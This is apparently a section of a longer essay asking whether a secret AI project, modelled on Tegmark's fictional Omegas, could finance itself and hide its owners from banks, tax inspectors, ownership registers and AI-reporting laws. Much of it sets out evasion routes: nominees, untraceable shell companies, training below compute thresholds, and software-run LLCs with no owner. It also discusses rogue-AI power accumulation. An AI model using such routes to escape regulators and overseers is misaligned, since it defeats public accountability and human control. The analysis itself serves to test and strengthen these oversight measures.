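AI companies' revenues show how much a project can earn by selling openly. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $185 million a day. At that rate, it takes in as much every two days as the Omegas would earn in a year at $1 million a day. Forlini reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue was roughly $50 billion at the end of November. The two companies' figures aren't directly comparable because, according to Epoch AI, Anthropic counts the full price of sales through cloud platforms, while OpenAI counts only its share.

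Despite its revenue, Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million that quarter, and Forlini reports that OpenAI expected to use up $45 billion more cash than it took in during 2026. Both companies could afford this because investors knew what they were paying for. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that before Anthropic sold shares to the public, it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it. The share sale brought in another $81 billion, according to *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026). A front company with an unexplained owner could hardly ask investors to cover losses on this scale, so a hidden project has to be profitable almost from the start.

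A well-known company also finds it easier to hire. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, a 2025 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that talented people can earn a good salary in many places but want the status of working on something important and famous. The essay gave this as one reason AI companies had not gone quiet, along with their need for investors and the fact that some of their bosses enjoy releasing products. Customers might also help with training, since a company can learn from how millions of people use its AI.

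Selling to the public exposes a company to competition, though a hidden project faces competition too. Anthropic told investors that price cuts and discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026.

### Why hide it anyway?

Most reasons for secrecy become stronger as the AI becomes more powerful. The Forum essay considered what a company might do if its AI could take over much of its research. If a hostile state stole that AI and had enough computers to run it, the company could lose its lead almost at once. Spies are more likely to look for such a system if they know it exists. A secret project needs less protection from hackers if nobody knows where to look, but it also can't ask its government for help.

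Rivals might also put everything they had into catching up if a company showed that it had started an intelligence explosion, because they would expect the winner to take all. But this is a weaker reason for secrecy than it was when Tegmark wrote his story, because competitors are already trying as hard as they can. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's stock-market prospectus as a plan to "close the loop" by having AI improve AI, and notes the company's claim that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't succeed.

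Companies still have good reason to hide how they make progress. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers", though it let METR report that Anthropic's research was speeding up.

Fear of government intervention is probably the strongest reason for keeping the AI itself secret. Public alarm over lost jobs or a possible catastrophe could lead a government to shut a company down or force it to slow down. A government might also nationalise a company whose AI could be used to seize power, as Bostrom expected. The Omegas have much more reason to fear intervention than an ordinary business does, because they plan to replace the existing governments and can't reasonably expect permission.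 Governments can also impose secrecy themselves. According to the Forum essay, a country with a very strong AI would want to use it for national security, and large military projects are secret by default.

The essay concluded that a secret intelligence explosion was somewhat unlikely but plausible. One reader doubted that the lead would be worth so much, because cheap models slightly behind the best can already do much of the same work. If that stays true, a hidden AI might be far cleverer than its competitors but earn only a little more.

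### Selling one model and keeping a better one

A company can sell its older AI to pay for secret work on newer AI. The Forum essay suggested this as a way to finance a secret intelligence explosion, with a guessed cost of $10 billion to $100 billion. For comparison, private investors paid about $21 billion in today's money for the Channel Tunnel. The sum no longer looks difficult for a leading AI company, since Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September 2026.

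The leading companies already do something like this, though not to finance a secret takeover. Mills reported that recent advances had made some unreleased models difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. One option under discussion is to let customers use such models' abilities only through products for business or science. Anthropic told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow down releases.

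In *If it's not safe for the public*, Brinton used a METR chart to compare Anthropic's public and internal models each day from late February to late September 2026. The internal models were ahead by an average of about five points on an index of AI ability. The chart dates each internal model from when most Anthropic employees could use it, so a large part of the company knew about these models, which made them far less secret than the Omegas' AI.

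The internal models may also matter more than a five-point gap suggests. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its mid-July models was low. But METR thought those models might already have passed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, expects the gap between internal and released models to grow. Releasing a model takes effort away from research, because the company must first build safeguards, arrange secure access through cloud providers and teach the model skills that don't help improve AI, such as making slide shows. Each release might also anger workers who fear for their jobs and provoke a government reaction, while the company could earn far more by reaching superintelligence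 first.

Competition limits how far a company's products can lag behind its best private model. Suppose that model is three months ahead of its rival's best, and the rival sells models two months behind its own best. The company can then sell a model almost five months behind its best and still have the strongest product on the market. If its product lags any further, customers have a reason to switch. OpenAI's revenue was about the same in late November as two months earlier, and the report that Forlini describes attributed this partly to the poor reception of GPT-6.2. But if all the leading companies hold back more, customers have no better product to switch to, so the gap between private and public models can grow without any of the companies losing business.

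Brinton proposes allowing companies to use only public models in their own AI research. Patel would require a model to spend at least 90 days on public release before it could help build its successor, although companies could still add safeguards and make it refuse dangerous requests. Either rule would make it harder for a famous company to build up a large hidden lead, but would do little about a team like the Omegas unless regulators already knew it had an AI to release.

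## Would ownership rules, banks and regulators reveal the owner?

A secret AI project still has to own things, and ownership leaves records. In an early discussion on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, a commenter called asr imagined a rogue AI with a large bank account, perhaps from insider trading, that hires people to buy equipment and slowly accumulates power. The commenter thought this was unlikely, but suggested that anyone worried about it should look for defences that would be useful even if no such AI appeared, such as very reliable financial auditing.

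Alexander Kruel, who wrote as XiXiDu and started the *Interview Series On Risks From AI* in 2011, doubted in the same discussion that money would help the AI much. He thought it couldn't simply use false identities or a front man to build huge companies, because running a company takes years and a lot of dealing with real people. He also thought the AI could hardly create another Intel or Apple without its creators noticing.

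Kruel's objection applies to an AI that hides from its creators. The Omegas are the creators, and they have real people to run their companies, so they only need to hide from outsiders. The auditors asr mentions would have to catch them.

### Who has to name an owner?

As of December 2026, a company formed in the United States does not have to tell the federal government who its beneficial owner is. Congress tried to change this with the Corporate Transparency Act of 2021. As Leddy explains in *Domestic entities off the hook for beneficial ownership reporting under final rule*, many kinds of business at first had to report their owners, officers and other controllers to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), an office of the Treasury. An owner was anyone who held at least 25 percent of the company or had substantial control over it. The Act's supporters expected the reports to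 help investigators uncover the abuse of shell companies.

In March 2025, FinCEN exempted domestic companies from reporting their beneficial owners. A rule that took effect on 14 August 2026 made the exemption permanent, according to Bisanz, Resnikoff and Barganz's *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons* (2026). In the U.S. Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026), FinCEN promised to delete the information that Americans had already sent in. Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* (2026) notes that only certain companies formed abroad and registered to do business in a US state still have to report. Even they can leave out American owners.

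The original law might have posed little risk to the Omegas either. It exempted companies with more than 20 full-time employees in the United States, an American office and more than $5 million in American sales on the previous year's tax return. A successful front company meets these conditions, unlike most shell companies. The Omegas' media company, which had an office in Manhattan, could have stopped reporting as soon as it had filed its first tax return.

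Britain is much stricter. Since 2016 its companies have had to list on a free, searchable public register anyone who holds more than 25 percent of their shares or votes, or otherwise has significant control. For years nobody checked the entries, which included a Mr XXXXXX and a Mr Jesus Christ resident in "Heaven" (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?*, 2022).

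In November 2025 the British government started requiring company directors and registered owners to prove their identity, and gave existing ones a year to comply. For most, an app or an official compares their face with a passport or similar document. This would stop Heinlein's Adam Selene or the Machine's Ernest Thornhill, who have no face to compare. It does much less to expose nominees. If a man has put his car wash in his sister's name, she can pass the check even though he keeps the profits.

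Every EU country also keeps a register of owners. The EU required countries to open these registers to everyone until its Court of Justice struck down the requirement in November 2022 on privacy grounds. Authorities, banks and people with a legitimate interest, such as journalists who investigate money laundering, can still search them. From 10 July 2027, a new regulation will apply the same definition of an owner across the EU, with a threshold of a 25 percent stake. The European Commission can lower the threshold to 15 percent for risky kinds of company. Nominees will have to disclose whom they act for. Under a directive that countries must adopt by the same date, registrars will be able to check entries and visit a company's premises.

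These laws follow a standard set by FATF, whose study of 106 concealment cases found nominees in most of them. In Recommendation 24, FATF asked countries in 2012 to ensure that authorities could obtain "adequate, accurate and timely information" on owners when they needed it. The 2022 revision added that a public body should hold the information, unless a country has another method that works as well. FATF evaluates countries but can't fine companies or arrest people. It publishes a list of countries with serious weaknesses, which makes foreign banks more cautious about dealing with them.

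If someone holds shares on a friend's behalf, British and EU rules treat the friend as the owner. A project that hid its ownership there would break the law even if it had earned all its money honestly, and the offence would give investigators a reason to search its offices. In the United States, a domestic company can lawfully keep its owner's name from FinCEN, so investigators would first need to suspect some other offence.

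### The shell-company experiment

It is hard to tell how well such rules work, because the known cases don't include owners who stayed hidden. Findley, Nielson and Sharman, in *Global Shell Games*, avoided this problem by posing as customers. In 2010 and 2011 they sent 7,466 emails to 3,773 firms that form companies for clients, in 182 countries. The emails came from 21 invented consultants who each wanted to set up a company to save tax, limit his liability and keep his business confidential. Each asked what a company would cost and which identity documents he had to provide.

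The researchers chose the consultant's background at random. In the placebo version, he came from a country with little corruption, such as Sweden or New Zealand. In another, he worked in government procurement and came from a country known for corruption, such as Uzbekistan. In a third, he was a citizen of a country associated with terrorism and worked for Muslim charities in Saudi Arabia. A firm complied fully with the international standard if it asked for a certified copy of a passport or other official photo identification.

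Of the firms that replied, 48 percent did not ask for proper identification, and 22 percent asked for no identification at all. One offered to form the company anonymously for an extra $25, and another asked only for the new company's name.

Many firms never replied, so the researchers also calculated a "Dodgy Shopping Count", the average number of firms a customer would have to email to get one offer of an untraceable company. In the international sample, 8.4 percent of all emails led to such an offer, which gives a count of 12. A high count is good news for investigators:

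| Firms or customers | Emails per untraceable company |
|---|---|
| Firms in tax havens | 25 |
| Firms in developing countries | 12 |
| Firms in rich countries | 8 |
| Placebo customer, international sample | 11.5 |
| Customer with a corruption risk, international sample | 11.3 |
| Customer with a terrorism risk, international sample | 18.5 |

The tax havens were about three times as strict as the rich countries that had spent years criticising them. Only 10 of the 1,722 firms in the separate American sample met the full standard. *Anonymous shell companies*, a related study by Allred, Findley and colleagues of 1,639 firms in 176 countries, also found that firms in rich countries complied less than those in developing ones.

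The customer who looked corrupt had no more trouble than the placebo customer. Telling firms about the international rules made little difference, though American firms became more careful when the email mentioned the US tax authority. A secret AI project would look more respectable than any of these customers, since a software consultant from California with no criminal record isn't on anyone's list of risks.

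The experiment has important limits. The researchers never bought a company, so a firm that didn't mention a passport in its emails might still have asked for one before completing the sale. They found the firms through Google, because no complete list exists. Some firms that never replied may have been refusing a suspicious customer. To test this, the researchers sent those firms a harmless message asking whether they were still in business. More than 90 percent ignored that too, so most of the silence probably had nothing to do with suspicion.

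The emails are also old, but newer ones gave similar results. In 2020 and 2021, after a decade of reforms, Findley and colleagues sent about 5,400 more requests for shell companies. The share that led to an untraceable company rose from 8.7 to 10 percent, and the share of fully compliant replies fell from 9.7 to 5.6 percent. The researchers put little weight on the decline because the list of firms had changed, but they thought it was hard to argue that the rules had become more effective. The requests predate Britain's identity checks, which should have made hiding an owner harder there.

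An untraceable company is also of little use until it has a bank account to receive payments. To open one, it must answer another set of questions from the bank.

### What would make an official look?

Banks, tax offices, stock-market regulators and merger authorities all collect information about owners, for different reasons. The table lists the main triggers for collecting it as of late 2026.

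| Check | Trigger | What it shows | Would lawful income from a secret AI trigger it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank's customer check | A company opens an account | The people named as its main owners and managers | Yes, like any other income paid into a bank |
| Suspicious-activity report | The bank suspects a crime or can't explain a payment | The account holder, the payments and the bank's reasons | Only if the income looks wrong for the business |
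| Tax return | A company does taxable business | Its income, its costs and some of its owners | Yes, but profit isn't suspicious in itself |
| Share-stake disclosure | An investor passes 5 percent of a US listed company, or 3 percent of a British one | The investor's name and the size of the stake | No |
| Merger review | A company makes a large acquisition, in the US generally above $133.9 million | Who ultimately controls the buyer, and where it competes with the target | No |
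| Foreign-investment review | A foreigner buys into a sensitive business | The chain of owners behind the buyer | No |

The last three checks apply only when the project spends its money on other companies. A project that starts its own businesses and keeps them off the stock market, as the Omegas mostly do, deals mainly with bankers and tax inspectors.

#### Banks

An American bank must ask a new business customer to name everyone who owns at least 25 percent of it and at least one person who runs it. The bank verifies that these people exist, but it can usually take the customer's word that they are the real owners unless it knows something that casts doubt on this. A nominee with a genuine passport is therefore as much of a problem for a bank as for the British register.

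*Banking bad?* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2024) describes a test of banks. This time the researchers did form shell companies, and they used them to ask for accounts at every internationally connected bank in the world. Some companies suggested corruption, terrorist financing or tax evasion, and others looked harmless. *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions* (2021), from the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ), reported early results showing that banks and other financial firms were still accepting high-risk customers. The version published in a political science journal, *Banking Bad?* (2025), was slightly more encouraging. It found that banks reacted to a customer's country, though only a little, and that the prospect of earning more from a customer did not easily sway them.

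A bank watches the payments after it opens an account. An American bank generally has to report a transaction of $5,000 or more if it suspects a crime, or if the payment makes no sense for that customer and the bank can find no reasonable explanation. This means it may have to report money that is legal. If a village bakery suddenly receives $1 million from a software company in another country, the bank should ask why and may have to file a report. It isn't allowed to tell the baker about the report.

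A front company has an advantage with banks because its income fits its business. A bank expects a streaming service to collect millions of 49-cent card payments, as the Omegas' service would. The bank might ask a few extra questions if the company grew fast, but the company could answer them with real viewing figures. The bank sees what customers paid for and has no reason to ask whether people or software wrote the scripts.

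The Omegas are more exposed in their first weekend on MTurk, when they collect their wages through thousands of accounts in the names of people who don't exist. If the money ends up in one place, the operation looks like a fraud ring, and it may be one. The work is real, but lying about who did it in order to get paid could count as wire fraud under American law. The profits, and anything the Omegas bought with them, would then be the proceeds of a crime, so Tegmark's project could have a money-laundering problem before it makes its first film.

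Even a good suspicious-activity report might not lead to any action. American banks and other financial companies filed about 4.6 million of these reports in the 2023 financial year, or about 12,600 a day. An investigator is most likely to read a particular report when they already have a name to search for from another source.

#### Taxes

To get a tax number, an American company must name a "responsible party", normally the person who ultimately owns or controls it. The IRS therefore collects much the same information that FinCEN has just stopped requiring. But it holds this information for tax purposes, and American law tightly restricts when officials may share tax records with other agencies.

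A tax inspector mainly wants to know whether a company has declared its profit, so she would have little reason to complain about a film company that earns $100 million a day and pays full tax on it. She might be more curious about its costs, because the studios it claims to pay in places like Yakutsk are fake and secretly belong to the company's owners.

Companies under common control have to charge each other roughly what unrelated companies would charge, because otherwise they could move their profits to whichever country has the lowest tax. An inspector might ask how the company had agreed on a price with a studio in Yakutsk, and want to see the contract, the studio's wage bill and its cameras. The Omegas might have to lie to the inspector even if they had paid all the tax they owed.

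Multinational groups with more than €750 million in yearly revenue also have to report their income, profits and staff country by country. At $100 million a day, the media company would earn that much in about nine days. Its report would show enormous profits and surprisingly few employees, but so do the reports of many real companies with subsidiaries in tax havens. An inspector who noticed the unusual productivity would probably suspect that the profits belonged in another country, rather than that a superhuman AI was involved.

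#### Buying shares and companies

An investor who acquires more than 5 percent of a company listed on the American stock market has to disclose the stake publicly. If he wants to influence the company, he normally has to disclose it within five business days and explain where the money came from and what he plans to do. Investors who act together count as one investor. For a newspaper group worth $1 billion, the disclosure threshold is $50 million, or 50 days of the Omegas' income from MTurk.

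These disclosures are the most dangerous for a secret project because anyone can read them. Journalists and rival investors study them for a living, and filing a false one is an offence. But they don't apply to private companies, and a successful newspaper can easily be private.

Merger officials receive more information, and most of it stays confidential. For a large enough deal, the buyer has to name its "ultimate parent", which can be a company or a person, and wait while officials decide whether the purchase would harm competition. Suppose the Omegas bought a left-wing television network through one company and a right-wing network through another. A truthful filing for the second deal would reveal that both had the same owner. The first deal might raise no competition question if the buyer had no other media business.

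Media companies face some extra rules. American broadcasters report their owners to the Federal Communications Commission. Since August 2025, the European Media Freedom Act has required news outlets in the EU to publish the names of their beneficial owners and of anyone whose shares give them influence over the business. This rule comes closest to revealing the owner to viewers of the Omegas' news channels, but it works only if the outlet knows who its owner is. An editor who has only met a nominee would publish the nominee's name in good faith.

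Foreign-investment officials probably ask the hardest questions, because they worry about hostile governments hiding behind respectable companies. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States can examine a foreign purchase even after it has gone through, and ask who controls each company in the ownership chain. It has no role when an American buys an American business. In Britain, any buyer, British or foreign, needs government approval before taking more than 25 percent of a company in certain sensitive areas, including AI and data infrastructure.

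A front company could legally avoid most of these reviews by building its own businesses instead of buying existing ones. The Omegas build their own data centres and start their own animation company. They need proxies mainly to buy existing news channels, and by then they have had a year to become rich.

The banker knows about the payments, the tax inspector about the suppliers, and the merger official about the latest purchase, but none of them knows about all three. Confidentiality rules make it hard for them to share what they know unless one of them already suspects a crime. asr's proposal for better auditing would help most if it connected these records, but that would also give governments a detailed view of everyone else's business.

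### Do AI developers have to report themselves?

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have trained a "frontier" model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. They must publish information about each such model they release and report serious safety incidents to the state. Developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year must also publish their safety plan and regularly send the state a summary of any catastrophic risks from using their models internally. This last duty matters most for a secret project because it covers models the public has never seen.

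A small but rich team could reach the threshold of 10^26 operations. An Nvidia H100 chip running at about 40 percent of its top speed does roughly 4 × 10^14 operations a second, so a training run of that size takes about 70 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, that costs about $140 million, which the Omegas could pay in less than five months on $1 million a day.

At that rate, the Omegas would earn $365 million a year, not yet enough to count as a large developer. Their film company would later take in $500 million every five days, but the legal threshold is based on income in the previous calendar year. If the film company had started in February, the extra duties would apply only from the following January. By then the Omegas would already be setting up their news channels.

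The EU's AI Act has a lower threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it, which would cost about $14 million by the same calculation. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. It must then test the model, reduce serious risks and protect it from theft.

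These duties apply to models that a developer places on the European market. According to the Act's introduction, a developer is exempt if it uses the model only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. The exemption might cover a secret AI that trades shares with its owners' money, but probably not one that writes, draws and animates films for European customers, because the films could not be made without it.

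So the Omegas could easily have a legal duty to report Prometheus, but to enforce it, officials would have to find out that Prometheus exists. Both laws rely mainly on developers to come forward, and neither requires companies to prove that they don't have a powerful AI. The Commission can open an investigation if experts warn it about a model, but the experts would have to know about the model. California's penalty is at most $1 million per violation, which the Omegas earn in a day. California also protects employees who report certain dangers, and a warning is much more likely to come from an employee than from the owners' own filings.

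The thresholds also measure computing rather than ability. Tegmark's Omegas succeed because they find better software. An AI that became very capable with less than 10^25 operations would fall below both limits. The European Commission can designate a smaller model as a systemic risk, but it would have to know the model existed.

The United States briefly had a broader federal rule, an executive order of October 2023 that required companies to tell the government about training runs above 10^26 operations and about very large computing clusters. It too relied on companies to report themselves, though a cluster is harder to hide than a model. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

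These laws would work better against the chief executive in the AI Futures Project's scenario than against the Omegas. Officials know where OpenBrain is, so they can ask what AI it uses internally and punish it for a false answer. But they might not discover that its AI is loyal to one man, because neither law requires a test that could reliably detect this.

### Could a company have no human owner?

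All these rules assume there is a person to find. The law professor Lynn LoPucki questioned this assumption in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018). Another law professor, Shawn Bayern, had argued in 2014 that anyone could give a computer program most of the practical powers of a legal person by putting it in control of a limited liability company (LLC). The company can own property, sign contracts and go to court, so a program that makes all the company's decisions can in effect do the same.

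Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, describes four steps that would leave an LLC under software's control with no owner. A founder forms the LLC and becomes its only member, the legal term for an LLC's owner. The company adopts an operating agreement that requires it to act as the software decides. The founder transfers the software and any equipment to the company, and then leaves. The company now has no members, but its agreement still gives legal effect to whatever the software does. The software need not be very clever, though Bayern notes that it should at least be able to hire a lawyer, since a company that doesn't respond to a lawsuit loses automatically.

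LoPucki thought companies controlled by software could have disastrous consequences. Software can use a company's identity to trade with people who don't know what they are dealing with. He expected such companies to do best in crime, because police can't imprison or deter a program. Governments, especially in the United States, didn't know who controlled companies, so they couldn't tell which ones had no human controller. If one state banned such companies, they could move to another, and states that compete for registration fees have little reason to drive them away.

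The lawyer Matt Scherer objected that Bayern had misread the law. Even if the wording of some LLC statutes allowed a company without members, he argued, they were never written for that purpose, and courts would not let a company carry on after its only member had left. Bayern replied that courts usually enforce a valid operating agreement, however strange, and that one-person companies had once seemed absurd too. He added that two LLCs could be members of each other, so that neither lacked a member, and that other states would probably recognise the arrangement if even one state allowed it.

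This reply defends LoPucki's legal premise but not his prediction of disaster. Bayern quoted LoPucki's warning that human survival may depend on rejecting the idea, but put off weighing its overall benefits and dangers. In a shorter article, also called *Algorithmic entities*, LoPucki wrote that legal scholars agree that anyone with the means can lawfully put an algorithm in control of a company. Scherer's objections show that this agreement is not complete.

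An ownerless company would also still depend on people. To open an ordinary account at an American bank, it has to name at least one human who runs it. A British company needs at least one human director, who now has to prove their identity. Cryptocurrency might let the software avoid a bank for a while, but it would still need people to sign for office space, deliveries and electricity. Even if a company can exist without an owner, as LoPucki argues, any of the people who deal with it might start to wonder who is in charge.

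In 2018 LoPucki also thought that algorithms might already be able to earn enough to cover their own costs, since most commentators believed software good enough to play Go could run a profitable business. Claude's loss when it ran an office shop in 2025 suggests that this was premature. That loss is a weaker objection in late 2026, when publicly available AI can do two in five freelance projects well enough to satisfy a reasonable client.

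*How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes using companies to make AIs easier to trace. It describes a homeowner whose household AI systems improve his internet connection by quietly using nearby networks, including a defence contractor's. Three months later, two FBI agents visit him. Because several AIs were involved, it is hard to tell which of them did it or who should be responsible.

The paper proposes a new kind of legal entity, the "A-corp", which AIs would run and humans would own. Each AI's actions would be traceable to a company and then to its human owner. AIs would need an A-corp to hold the property and money they use, so they would have reason to share control of it only with AIs that had the same goals. Over time, each company should behave more like a single agent that a court could recognise and hold to account.

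This could help the FBI with ordinary AI agents that cause damage while working for somebody. It would help less with Prometheus or Sable, because an AI that wants to stay hidden could use a conventional company with a human nominee, or an A-corp whose registered owner is a nominee. But if honest AIs normally worked through A-corps, people would have more reason to suspect an AI that didn't.

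## How large have hidden owners grown before they were exposed?

The Walt Disney company, a group of Silicon Valley investors, a New York trader and the CIA have all secretly bought things on a large scale. Like the Omegas with their companies, each had to keep outsiders from connecting the purchases, though none had a hidden AI. The public eventually found out about all four, so there is a record of how large they grew, how long the secret lasted and what exposed them.

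### Disney's land in Florida

In November 1963 Walt Disney chose central Florida for a second theme park, and his company wanted 5,000 to 10,000 acres there. The company hid that it was the buyer because landowners who knew of its interest might have held out for a far higher price, as the Los Angeles Times' *How Disney used shell companies to start its Magic Kingdom* (2016) explains. Technology companies still buy land for data centres under other names.

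Vagnini's *How Walt Disney World Found Its Home in Florida* describes how a Disney lawyer, Robert Price Foster, handled the land purchases and introduced himself as Bob Price. Walt Disney's brother Roy stayed at a Miami hotel as Roy Davis, which matched the initials on his luggage. At first a Miami lawyer took the options on the larger tracts in his own name. That started too many rumours, so Disney set up companies to hold the land, such as Tomahawk Properties and Bay Lake Properties. According to Florida Memory, the state archives' website, there were nine "front" companies, though a company that only holds land is closer to a shell company.

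Foster thought he could finish buying the land in six months, but he needed eighteen. Part of the area was divided into five-acre lots that a Mr Munger had sold by mail order half a century earlier, often to people who had never been to Florida. Foster had to find the owners in California, Texas, Rhode Island and elsewhere, and one in Tennessee never sold.

In the end Disney bought 27,440 acres, about 43 square miles, for $4.9 million, or an average of $180 an acre. The total is roughly $50 million in today's money. If the news had pushed the average price up to even $1,000 an acre, the same land would have cost $27 million.

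People noticed the purchases long before they knew who was behind them. The Miami Herald's *The secret Florida land deal that became Walt Disney World* recalls that in May 1965 the newspaper revealed that a Miami law firm had spent $5 million in cash on land near Orlando. People guessed that the buyer was Ford, Lockheed or Howard Hughes, or that the site was for an atomic energy laboratory. Disney's team encouraged the wrong guesses. Foster flew openly to St. Louis, where McDonnell Aircraft had its headquarters, on his way to visit his mother in Kansas City. A property consultant who worked with him sent people postcards of Boeing from Seattle. Both aircraft makers soon appeared in the rumours.

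On a press visit to Disney's studio that autumn, Emily Bavar, a reporter for the *Orlando Sentinel*, asked Walt whether he was buying the land. He avoided the question and explained why Florida would be a poor place for a park, but he knew a suspicious amount about its climate and tourist numbers. According to MousePlanet's *Emily Bavar Spills the Beans*, her editors gave her first article a cautious headline and later apologised for underplaying it. On 24 October the paper named Disney on its front page, and the governor confirmed the story the next day.

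The exposure did Disney little harm, because by then it had bought most of the land it wanted and planned to announce the project three weeks later anyway. The Walt Disney Company reports that a nearby acre sold for $131,000 soon after the announcement, more than 700 times the average price Disney had paid per acre. One sale is weak evidence of prices across the area, but it suggests why Disney had kept its purchases secret.

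### Flannery Associates in California

Flannery Associates, a Delaware company, hid its investors and its plans. It described its business as agriculture, and in 2018 it began buying grazing land in Solano County, about 50 miles from San Francisco. Its founder, the former Goldman Sachs trader Jan Sramek, wanted to build a city there. His backers included the venture capitalists Michael Moritz and Marc Andreessen, the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, and Laurene Powell Jobs.

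Flannery Associates kept its backers secret for about five years while it bought land in Solano County, California. Breslau and Giles (2023), in *Silicon Valley elites want to build a new city outside San Francisco*, put its holdings at 52,000 acres, or 81 square miles, which made it the largest landowner in the county. It had made more than 100 purchases and spent over $800 million.

A secret buyer has the same trouble with market capacity as a secret seller. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Model City Monday 9/4/23* (2023), Flannery was trying not to reveal "how rich and desperate" it was to anyone who could raise prices, but its wealth was much harder to hide than its name. It offered some owners $15,000 an acre for land that Flannery said had cost them between $470 and $2,800 an acre, and they asked for more. At $2,800 an acre, all 52,000 acres would have cost $146 million. The owners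 may have bought long ago, when land was cheaper, but they could still tell that a rich buyer badly wanted their land.

In May 2023 Flannery sued a group of landowners for conspiring to raise prices. Fortune (2023) reported that Flannery accused them of inflating the value of their property by $170 million. To make its case, Flannery had to disclose when it started buying and how much it had spent, which drew far more attention to it. Any hidden owner whose front company goes to court faces this problem, because the other side's lawyers will ask questions and reporters can read the answers.

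#### What the investigators could not find out

The land Flannery bought almost surrounded Travis Air Force Base, a major military airfield. John Garamendi, the local congressman, asked the Treasury, the FBI and the Air Force whether Flannery was connected to a Chinese company that had tried to buy land near a base in North Dakota. California Local, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that the Air Force and the Treasury were investigating but had not been able to work out who owned Flannery. Delaware lets companies keep their owners' names from the public.

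Flannery's lawyer told the *Journal* that US citizens controlled the company and that 97 percent of its capital came from American investors, with the rest from Britain and Ireland, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *Secretive $800M Purchase of Farmland Near California Air Base Raises Security Concerns*. This was reassuring about Chinese ownership, but it didn't name anyone.

In August 2023 CNN reported that the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States was reviewing the purchases, according to Task & Purpose. The committee works in confidence, so it may have known more than the press did. But two weeks later the *New York Times* named Sramek and his investors. It also described Moritz's pitch for the city, which would not have appeared in any land record.

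Flannery was already coming into the open. The week before, Solano residents had received a poll by text and phone about a new city with tens of thousands of homes and a large solar farm. The investors needed voters' approval to build it on farmland, so they had to reveal the plan at some point. Fortune (2024) reported that the company filed papers in January 2024 for a ballot measure on a community of 50,000 people that might eventually grow to 400,000.

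The investors kept their land, as Disney had. But Garamendi thought a sensible developer would have spent those four years working with local people instead of buying in secret and then suing them. A secret AI project that wanted to win elections could have a similar problem, because voters who might have accepted its plans could object to the secrecy.

### Archegos

Archegos Capital Management was the family office of the trader Bill Hwang, meaning a firm that invested his family's money. He owned it openly but hid how much of other companies' stock it stood to gain or lose money on.

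Archegos built its hidden positions through contracts called total return swaps. Suppose it wants to bet $100 million on a media company. It makes a deal with a bank instead of buying the shares. If the shares rise by 10 percent, the bank pays Archegos $10 million, and if they fall by 10 percent, Archegos pays the bank $10 million. To avoid gambling on the price, the bank buys $100 million of the shares itself, and they appear under the bank's name. Archegos only has to put up a deposit, called margin. If the deposit is $20 million, a 10 percent rise in the shares earns Archegos a profit equal to half its deposit, and a 20 percent fall wipes the deposit out.

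The US stock-market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), sued Hwang and three colleagues over the scheme. The SEC's *Complaint* (2022) alleges that Archegos switched from shares to swaps whenever its stake in a company neared the 5 percent disclosure threshold, and that its chief risk officer sent round a daily report to make sure the stake stayed below it. Archegos used about a dozen banks, and each could see only its own part of the trading.

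It grew extremely fast:

| Date | Archegos's own capital | Total size of its bets |
|---|---|---|
| 31 March 2020 | $1.6 billion | $10.2 billion |
| 1 January 2021 | $7.7 billion | $54 billion |
| 22 March 2021 | over $36 billion | over $160 billion |

By the time Bill Hwang's investment firm Archegos collapsed in 2021, its shares and swaps together were equivalent to more than 70 percent of the shares in GSX Techedu, a Chinese education company, and more than half of those in the American broadcaster ViacomCBS. Yet Fortune (2021) noted that Hwang had never filed the quarterly list of holdings that managers with over $100 million in American shares must publish.

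Much of this wealth existed only because Archegos kept buying. Its trades often made up more than a fifth of a day's trading in a share, which pushed up the price. When an analyst asked in June 2020 whether a rise in ViacomCBS was a sign of strength, Hwang replied, "No. It is a sign of me buying." The higher prices counted as profits, which Archegos used as margin for more swaps.

Archegos couldn't have sold its position in ViacomCBS without pushing the share price back down. The shares reached $100 on 22 March 2021, when the position was worth $28.6 billion. A month later they closed at $41.71, and the same position would have been worth $11.9 billion.

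In February 2021 an employee at one of Archegos's banks noticed that the largest known shareholders of GSX were mostly banks, as they would be if one investor had swaps with all of them. The employee worried that Archegos might hold almost 20 percent of the company. The true figure was about 59 percent. According to the SEC, Hwang's head trader persuaded the employee that the banks must be holding the shares for other clients, and the bank let Archegos buy more. Archegos had also told another bank that its largest position was 35 percent of its capital, when its two largest were 80 and 70 percent.

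The secret came out in late March, when some of the shares fell, the banks demanded more margin, and Archegos couldn't pay. It collapsed in less than a week. The banks and brokers lost more than $10 billion, according to the Hedge Fund Law Report's *SEC, CFTC and DOJ Charge Archegos and Principals*.

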